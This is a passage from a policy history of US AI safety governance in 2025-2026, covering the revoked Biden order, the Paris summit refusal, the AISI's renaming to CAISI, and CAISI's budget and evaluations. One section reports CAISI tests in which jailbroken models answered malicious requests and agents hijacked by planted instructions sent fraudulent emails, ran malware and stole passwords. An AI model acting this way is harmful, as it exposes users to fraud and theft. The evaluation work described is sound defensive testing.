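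|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models and holders of large computing clusters | Required by the order and collected by survey | Duty ended |
| Permanent system of quarterly reports | Proposed rule | Lost the instruction behind it |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud companies | Instruction to propose regulations | Instruction ended, but the emergency powers remained |
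| Studies, guidelines and recommendations | Mostly complete, according to the Biden administration | Stayed unless an agency withdrew them |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | In force as two memoranda | Stayed in force until revised |
| AISI and its testing agreements | Operating within the Commerce Department | Continued, subject to review |

Most of the order consisted of tasks for agencies. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 distinct requirements. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, the Biden administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few with deadlines in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, concluded that repealing the order itself therefore had "little substantive impact".

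Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals that completed recommendations and reports would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

The claim that the work was finished comes largely from the administration that ordered it. When Stanford HAI researchers checked an earlier set of such claims, they could apparently confirm about seven in ten. They found 11 requirements (16%) still in progress and no conclusive evidence for another nine (13%). Checking was difficult because only a few agencies published clear and timely updates. The researchers last updated their tracker's findings in June 2024 and closed the tracker after the revocation, so it does not cover the order's final seven months.

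The reporting duty was ongoing, so it ended when Trump revoked the order. The rule that would have made the reports permanent was still only a proposal. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security had kept the order's threshold for models but raised the minimum connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower ones. Trump did not have to repeal the proposed rule, because the bureau could leave it unfinished without the public notice and explanation that withdrawing a final regulation usually involves.

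The government still had the legal power to ask for the reports. The Defense Production Act remained law, and Trump stated in the order of 20 January that it did not impair any authority the law gave to an agency. Biden had relied on the 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks for the cloud reports, and Trump told Congress in his March letter that this emergency was still in effect. Trump or a later president could therefore revive both kinds of reporting without new legislation, although a company might challenge the requirements in court.

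The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, had issued the two memoranda on the government's own AI. The first, in March 2024, told agencies how to evaluate and monitor the AI they used and reduce its risks. The second, in October 2024, covered buying AI. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the March memorandum one of the most important results of Biden's order. Trump gave the Office 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise both as necessary to fit the new policy, so agencies still had to follow them in the meantime.

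Trump initially spared Biden's January 2025 order on data centres, but revoked it on 23 July 2025 in another order, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. He may have spared it at first because he shared its aim of building data centres faster, and then replaced it once his officials had written their own version.

### What safety testing lost

The revocation hurt safety testing most by ending companies' duty to report. Officials then depended on what companies chose to share about their red-team tests and the security of their model weights. The AISI still had its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but another company could now train a model above the threshold with no duty under the order to inform the government.

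Companies with voluntary agreements are also likely to be the most willing to cooperate. A reporting duty is most useful for the others, including a new developer that has made no promises or an established one that has found something embarrassing in its tests.

The loss was smaller than it might have been, because the order gave officials no power to stop the release of a dangerous model and the quarterly reports had not begun. But the government gave up a partly built system that would probably have become more useful as more companies trained models above the threshold.

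The AISI could continue its work, but its staff no longer had a presidential order making safety tests a priority, and the President had now ordered agencies to remove obstacles to AI dominance. An official deciding whether to press a company for early access to a model would have had reason to hesitate. That effect is hard to measure because it would mainly consist of requests that officials didn't make.

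Revoking the order's instructions for tasks already completed was mainly symbolic. The memoranda on the government's own AI affected people whose dealings with an agency depended on that AI, but they had little to do with testing the most capable models.

### How often presidents revoke orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a method for estimating how long something lasts and what raises or lowers its risk of ending. Her results supported her theory that how long an order lasts depends on both its fixed features and the changing political climate.

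Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, later corrected errors in her data, including the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. Her results stayed broadly similar after the corrections, but many of the estimated effects shrank, disappeared or changed direction when the two researchers added or removed other variables. The most robust finding was that orders were at greater risk when the sitting president's views differed from those of the president who had signed them.

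An analysis of about 6,500 executive orders issued from 1937 to January 2021 found that presidents had revoked about 1,600 of them, or one in four. An order had an 11% chance on average of being revoked in the next presidential term, and the chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Orders that directly moved or committed government property, money or staff were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked, because revoking an order does not bring back land already sold or documents already released.

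The 2023 AI order mostly required officials to write guidance, collect reports and set up working groups. Under Lowande and Poznansky's coding rules, such measures generally count as easy to reverse.

Thrower's manuscript *Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 non-ceremonial executive orders issued between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, or 32.9%. The average chance of revocation in a given year was 1.1%, so the 2023 AI order, which lasted less than fifteen months, was short-lived. But that average includes many years in which the president who signed the order was still in office. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the president's opponents controlled Congress, and Trump took office with Republican majorities in both houses.

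Party, Congress and timing therefore all made revocation more likely in January 2025. Thrower wrote that month in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, published in The Fulcrum, that all recent presidents had revoked orders, especially in their first year. Trump had also promised this revocation in his campaign, so keeping the order would have been more surprising than revoking it.

Trump revoked an unusually large number of Biden's orders. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and Obama revoked nine of Bush's, according to *Between Two Fires*, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's after taking office in 2017. *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, reports that Biden revoked 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days. Trump revoked 91 of Biden's in January and February 2025.

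Lowande and Poznansky point out that Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, so Lawfare was wrong to describe the order of 20 January as the most extensive set of revocations ever issued in one order. However, Reagan's White House described the orders he revoked as obsolete or inactive, while many of the orders on Trump's list were current policies of the president he had just replaced.

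Trump revoked the AI order and 66 others with one signature, so the inclusion of any one of them is weak evidence of his views on its subject. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the AI order, because he had singled it out during the campaign and followed the revocation with an order on AI alone.

### Public opinion in the research and in the stated reasons

*Between Two Fires* also tests whether public opinion keeps presidents from revoking orders. When the share of Americans who disapproved of the president rose from 28% to 46%, the odds that he would revoke a given order in a given year fell by 83%. The salience of the order's issue, measured by how many people told Gallup that issue was the country's most important problem, had no statistically significant effect.

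These results suggest that a president's overall popularity matters more than public attention to the issue. Thrower did not measure support for each order, so the results do not show whether popular orders last longer. Majority support might have given the 2023 AI order some protection, but these estimates provide no evidence of that.

Public opinion on AI played almost no part in the administration's stated reasons for revoking Biden's AI order. When Trump called Biden's practices "deeply unpopular", he was introducing complaints about diversity, borders and climate. His own AI order of 23 January did not mention voters' views, and the White House fact sheet cited no polls or public complaints about AI rules. The fact sheet's closest appeal to voters was the statement that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke Biden's order.

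Keeping a campaign promise is a legitimate democratic reason for revoking the order, and some voters may have supported Trump because of this promise. But it had received little attention, and fewer than half of Republicans in the July 2024 poll on repeal wanted the order gone. The administration did not mention pressure from its voters over AI in January, although it had good reason to do so if it was responding to that pressure. This is only modest evidence that it was not, because presidents rarely cite polls in official documents and may not state their real motives there.

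## February 2025: the United States declines to sign in Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, following the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. This was the Trump administration's first big decision about the diplomacy that had begun at Bletchley, and it came three weeks after the administration revoked Biden's AI order.

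The French summit differed from the British one in size and subject. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, while France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The main themes were now investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

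### What the declaration contained

The "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, benefits for workers, sustainability and international cooperation. Its practical measures were modest. Some countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and proposed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

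The statement covered safety in one short paragraph and a few adjectives. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The text does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), was therefore misleading in calling it a safety declaration.

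Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final text, so these omissions were not a last-minute concession. The article also reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other counts differ slightly, and Digital Watch's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also lists organizations such as the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. China's signature surprised some observers (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

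### Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that governments were usually too afraid of risk when they met to discuss new technology. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

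His evidence was mostly economic. He said the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028 and that more than half would probably go to the United States, which he credited to the country's open regulatory environment. In Europe, he said, small firms faced endless compliance costs under the EU's privacy law, and some companies had simply blocked European users.

Vance also argued that the companies asking most insistently for safety rules often already dominated the market, so politicians should ask whether a rule would benefit the public or the company. This is a fair question, because costly rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, but the answer depends on whom a rule covers. The reporting thresholds in Biden's order were so high that the startups and graduate students Vance wanted to protect would rarely have had anything to report.

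In the rest of the speech, Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He pledged to keep American AI free of "ideological bias" and attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for policing opinions that governments considered misinformation. He also promised policies to ensure that AI made workers more productive rather than replacing them.

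Without naming China, Vance warned other countries against buying cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian governments, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to keep adversaries from gaining capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He accepted, then, that some AI capabilities were dangerous, at least in the hands of hostile governments.

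The Colorado broadcaster KRDO quoted Vance as saying that the new approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that governments had to focus on the opportunities. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful.

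Vance used the word "unpopular" for the social agendas that he accused governments, businesses and non-profits of promoting through AI. He did not argue that Americans wanted fewer safety rules. Politicians do not normally discuss their own voters in speeches to foreign leaders, so this omission is weak evidence of his motives. But he was not expressing a known Republican majority view against international oversight, since most Republicans in the University of Maryland survey had favoured international inspections of large AI projects.

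### Why the United States did not sign

Vance explained what he disliked about regulation, but the administration did not say why it had refused to sign this declaration. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that it gave no immediate explanation. Later that week, Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, still reported no specific reason for the refusal.

Other accounts give further reasons but name no American official. CSIS wrote that the United States had reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times had reported on the summit's first day that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for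 RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, cites the Times report.

| Possible objection | Source | What the declaration contains |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive regulation | Vance's speech | No rules for companies |
| Ideological bias and censorship | Vance's speech | Calls for inclusive AI and work on information integrity |
| Authoritarian partners | Vance's speech | China's signature |
| Diversity and inclusivity | CSIS and RUSI | Repeated references to both |
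| The environment | CSIS and RUSI | A priority on sustainability and an energy observatory |
| The United Nations and multilateral cooperation | CSIS and RUSI | Support for several UN initiatives |
| Existential risk | RUSI | No mention |

The objections about diversity, the environment and the United Nations fit the text best. Transformer had already questioned, based on the draft, whether the Trump administration would sign a statement so focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Vance's complaint about regulation fits less well. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green pointed out in *Expert Comment* that the declaration shared his stated aims of preventing a few companies from dominating the market and making AI benefit workers. It also favoured open models, which he had defended during the campaign.

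If The Times was right, the United States wanted three omissions and got only the one on existential risk. That omission might have happened anyway, given Bouverot's views and the contents of the January draft. A US demand for it would still be the clearest sign that the administration opposed safety language in particular, but the only evidence of such a demand is one newspaper report.

### Britain's refusal

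In a brief explanation of Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, including on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to environmental commitments. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office denied that Britain was following the United States.

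Not everyone believed the British government's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States and partly acting on its existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Starmer was also trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the refusal because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners.

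The day before Vance's speech, Politico reported that, according to its sources, Britain would not sign (cited in UKTN, 2025). Britain was therefore not reacting to the speech, but its officials could still have known or guessed what the United States would do. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States refused to sign, Britain should strongly consider refusing too.

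RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* offered a more favourable interpretation, suggesting that Britain might have been defending what it began at Bletchley. Britain's continued spending on AI safety research supports this. But it could have signed and then published its reservations, as governments often do with texts they consider too weak.

Starmer led a centre-left Labour government, and his decision not to sign did not depend on how American voters' views divided by party. Governments did not split neatly between left and right either, since the right-wing governments of Hungary and Italy signed. If Britain acted for its stated reasons, a government could reject the text without abandoning AI safety, so the American refusal alone is poor evidence of a retreat. If Britain was following Washington, leaders in one country influenced leaders in another, and voters need not have played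 any part.

The British and American governments apparently had different objections to the text. Britain wanted it to say more about national security. The United States reportedly wanted less on diversity and the environment, subjects that already divided Republicans from Democrats. The administration could therefore have rejected the text for partisan reasons, even though Britain also declined to sign and American voters had not polarized over AI safety.

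### Whether the refusal was a retreat from safety

Many people who worked on AI safety disliked the declaration too. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Davies that this weakness had led countries not to sign. That plausibly explains Britain's decision, but neither Vance's speech nor the reported American objections support it as an explanation for the US decision.

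Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that the company published. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they were following their safety plans, and to help measure whether models could carry out cyberattacks, assist with weapons or act dangerously on their own. He criticized the summit as a whole and did not defend the decision to refuse its declaration. Vance had told politicians to be suspicious when the heads of leading companies asked for rules, as Amodei was doing.

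Other critics were more worried about harms that AI was already causing. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science, told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address real-world risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that it included no tools for holding technology companies accountable. But Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the declaration's move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work.

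As these criticisms show, a government could have refused to sign out of concern for AI safety, but it would probably then have asked for stronger language on severe risks. Vance told the summit to worry less about safety, and the only reported American demand on safety was for weaker language. The refusal was therefore a retreat from safety in the administration's priorities, although the declaration contained very little safety policy.

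### What was lost after Bletchley

Like the Bletchley declaration, the Paris declaration was not binding. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note by EU officials, classed it as a non-binding instrument. Signing it would therefore have placed no legal duty on the United States.

The most concrete loss was a set of thresholds for severe risks, the next step in the work begun at Bletchley. At Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and they hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Transformer noted that the Paris text contained neither such thresholds nor a plan to agree on them. An American signature would not have added them, though a US government that cared about the thresholds might have pressed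 for them during the negotiations. France and the countries that signed share the responsibility for leaving them out.

The summit also gave companies less reason to explain their safety plans in public. At Seoul, AI companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and CSIS found that many had done so by the Paris meeting. But according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, presentations on these frameworks took place in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report was relegated to a back room in the official programme. That report, a scientific review of AI risks by about 100 experts, came out of the Bletchley summit.

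Most of the companies building the most advanced models were in the United States, so an international standard would have been hard to apply to them if the US government did not accept it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the United States was more likely to support an agreement limited to the security risks of the most advanced models than a declaration that also covered diversity and social harms.

For the time being, the British and American institutes continued to work together on testing, and the United States still chaired the international network of AI safety institutes. This cooperation depended on the AISI, and CSIS reported widespread rumours at the summit that the institute would soon drop "safety" from its name.

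## June 2025: the AI Safety Institute is renamed

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As rumoured in Paris, the new name dropped the word "safety", but the institute kept much of the testing it had begun under Biden.

### Four months of uncertainty

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). The director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head.

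On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, roughly one in seven of its employees, and described the institute as "gutted". The planned cuts targeted probationary employees, who are mostly new to their jobs and easier to fire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) pointed out that nearly everyone at the young institute was on probation.

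Critics of the cuts appealed to national security, probably the argument most likely to persuade this administration. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". The head of the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its ability to detect nuclear and biological risks from AI. Meyer (2025) quotes both in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

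The cuts turned out much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, and Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in offices running the government's semiconductor programme and that none were technical staff. Lutnick, who took over the Commerce Department in February, had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing. He had also said he wanted "light-touch" standards for AI, like those NIST developed for cybersecurity.

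The institute's instructions to its outside research partners changed before it was renamed. Smith (2025), citing a report in WIRED, wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It now told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", a phrase from Trump's January order. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that by April the President's directive was raising questions about how politics would affect research at an agency that prided itself on being apolitical.

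Even so, the administration seems to have considered keeping "safety" in the name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources for the planned new name, one of whom had seen a draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Lutnick announced a different name. If the report was accurate, officials dropped the word only after drafting the institute's tasks.

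### Lutnick's statement

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute tested models only with their developers' consent.

Lutnick then promised that commercial AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The next day Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, called the language "somewhat contradictory", because the centre was meant to uphold national security standards without using them to limit innovators.

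Lutnick told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

He did not define "demonstrable". Testers can set a model hacking tasks in a closed environment to show that it can help with a cyberattack, but it is harder to show that a future model might escape human control, a danger Biden's order had named. The words "such as" left room for other risks, but an official with a small budget would probably start with the three listed.

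Two of the six tasks dealt with foreign AI. The centre was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and check adversaries' systems for malign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways to gain access or trigger harmful behaviour.

Lutnick also gave the centre a diplomatic task, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Vance had made the same case in Paris. Other governments have less reason to trust the centre's test findings on American products if it also lobbies against regulating those products.

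### What the centre kept, lost and gained

| Work | Under the AISI | In Lutnick's statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing companies' models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers | Kept |
| National security evaluations | Nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other risks | "Demonstrable" risks, with cyber, biological and chemical examples | Kept, with a narrower emphasis |
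| Work with other agencies | Chair of a testing taskforce | Joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| AI-generated content | Research on telling it from real content | Not listed | Dropped |
| Bias and discrimination | Partners encouraged to look for both | Not listed | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Less prominent | Two of the six tasks | Expanded |
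| Foreign governments | Cooperation on safety science | Resistance to regulation of American technology | Largely replaced |

The testing taskforce, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), is the clearest case of continuity. NIST reported that it kept growing under CAISI and included more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

Kelly had made work on AI-generated content a priority. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, her plans in March 2024 included watermarking, or putting a hidden mark in AI-generated material so that people can identify it. Her institute had also discussed shared ground rules with allied governments so that companies could compete on equal terms across borders.

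Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and said that it would stop working on bias and disinformation, as Meyer reported. Because Britain's government was centre-left, the new American name and the omission of social harms are weak evidence of a specifically Republican agenda, though the wording about censorship and foreign regulation is better evidence.

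### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the administration published the action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave the renamed centre a larger role than Lutnick had given it.

The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. It listed radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons alongside the three risks Lutnick had named. Its reason for testing American models was that they were the most advanced, so any dangers in them were probably "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. An administration that wanted to beat China could accept this reason even if it disliked talk of AI safety.

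The plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood". It recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out why a model produces a given output;
- control, or keeping AI systems within the limits people set;
- robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

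These are central subjects in AI safety research, and they covered some of what Lutnick's focus on demonstrable risks left out. CAISI was also to help agencies evaluate their own AI, hold meetings on testing methods at least twice a year, help set standards for high-security data centres, prepare for AI failures, and share warnings about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure.

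Other parts of the plan were more partisan. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

The plan did not oblige the centre to do any of this, or Congress to fund it. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, noted that the plan's recommendations to agencies were not legally binding.

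Officials also removed "safety" from the name of the AISI's consortium of outside organizations, which helped develop guidelines. The plan had already called it the "NIST AI Consortium". NIST formally changed the name in May 2026 and gave the consortium new goals of AI innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). Its six task groups would still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

### What the centre tested

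CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

The largest differences were in security. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. They also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely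 to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". The centre's next report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by NIST that December, was less favourable to American models. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed in hacking, solving 40.0% of the tasks in one test while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But it scored 93.1% on one of the two mathematics tests, the highest score in the comparison and slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

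The centre tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These reports required skilled staff and new tests, so the February 2025 predictions that the institute was finished proved wrong.

CAISI tested American models too. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the centre had worked with the British institute, OpenAI and Anthropic to find security flaws in the two companies' systems. Both companies then published accounts of what they had fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the work as part of its voluntary agreements with the two governments.

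In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Musk's xAI had not joined the other large companies that signed up to help the AISI in 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic "to reflect Trump administration priorities". Pre-release testing therefore continued and expanded to more companies, though not necessarily on the 2024 terms.

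CAISI published detailed reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, while the public learned about flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the companies themselves. The government may have had good reasons for this, since publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, and companies might refuse to cooperate if officials embarrassed them. But the reports on Chinese models suited the administration's message of American dominance, so they are little evidence of whether the centre could publish findings the administration disliked.

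Even that flow of reports was uncertain by June 2026, when Republican Senator Ted Budd called for the centre to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre did complete a model assessment that July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

### Money and staff

Congress provided up to $10 million for the renamed centre, CAISI, for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ. This was the same sum it had given the AISI for 2024. Congress also gave NIST as a whole $492 million more than Trump had requested.

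IFP put the centre's resources at about $15 million a year, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The think tank estimated that each technical employee would cost roughly $350,000 a year, so the centre could pay for about 43 if it spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. IFP calculated that CAISI needed $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and at least $84 million to carry out everything in the action plan. The United States would have had to spend $850 million to match the share of government spending that Britain devoted to its institute.

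IFP was arguing for a larger budget, and its estimates depend on how much testing one thinks the country needs. But the administration also came to think the centre needed more money. In January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The White House requested $27 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, partly to test frontier models more quickly. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show that the administration proposed cutting the agency's main research account to $729.2 million, from the $1.2 billion Congress had provided for 2026, while adding $17 million for AI.

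### A change of priorities or a change of name

A month after his first reaction to the renaming, Carvão took a stronger view. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the government had moved from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and competitiveness. They thought security was easier to measure than safety but potentially too narrow, because safety also implies a commitment to limiting harm in general and preparing for catastrophic risks that may still be years away.

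Others saw more continuity. MeriTalk took Lutnick's statement to mean that the department would not abandon safety concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had condemned the threatened cuts, welcomed the centre's focus on security flaws and model evaluation. It also asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

Carvão and his co-authors are right about the work the centre lost. Changes to the instructions for research partners, the list of tasks and the centre's role abroad reduced attention to social harms or international cooperation on safety. Their argument is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Less than three weeks after their article appeared, the administration recommended research on control and interpretability, and the centre later signed agreements with more companies.

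The new name may have protected this testing. After Vance's speech in Paris, the administration could probably request money more easily for a centre devoted to standards and innovation than for one devoted to safety. The reported plan to keep "safety" in the name counts against this explanation, because it suggests that some officials thought they could defend the word.

There is little sign that voters had asked for either change. Lutnick cited no public demand in his statement, and he addressed his promise to "innovators". The new mandate more closely matched what OpenAI wanted. In March 2025, the company had proposed reimagining the AISI as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government, and in June Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact". This does not prove that he took the idea from OpenAI, since other companies and officials may have wanted the same thing.

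Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments submitted for the action plan. Almost 94% of civil society respondents emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from big technology companies favoured faster development with fewer constraints. The administration had therefore received many requests for safety and accountability by the time Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name. The commenters were not a random sample of voters, however, so these figures cannot replace a poll.

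## What voters and Congress did during the 2025 retreat

While the administration gave up its commitments, most voters in both parties still wanted the government to regulate AI. Polls taken between March and December 2025 indicate that Republicans had not turned against regulation by the time Lutnick renamed the AISI. The polls also show differences between the parties that don't appear in the headline figures. In Congress and in the states, Republicans disagreed about whether states should be free to pass their own AI laws.

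### Equal concern, opposite trends

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It put the question to 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, starting six days after Lutnick announced the AISI's new name. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited.

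Two years earlier, Republicans had been the more worried party by 13 points. Republican concern stood at 59% in 2023, a record high for the question, according to Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site. It then fell nine points to 50%. Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited changed little, from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025), because the movements in the two parties partly offset each other. In the June sample, 46% of people supported or leaned towards the Republicans and 48% the Democrats. The nine-point fall among Republicans therefore lowers the national figure by about four points, and the five-point rise among Democrats raises it by a little over two. Together they produce a fall of about two points, which matches Pew's national figures.

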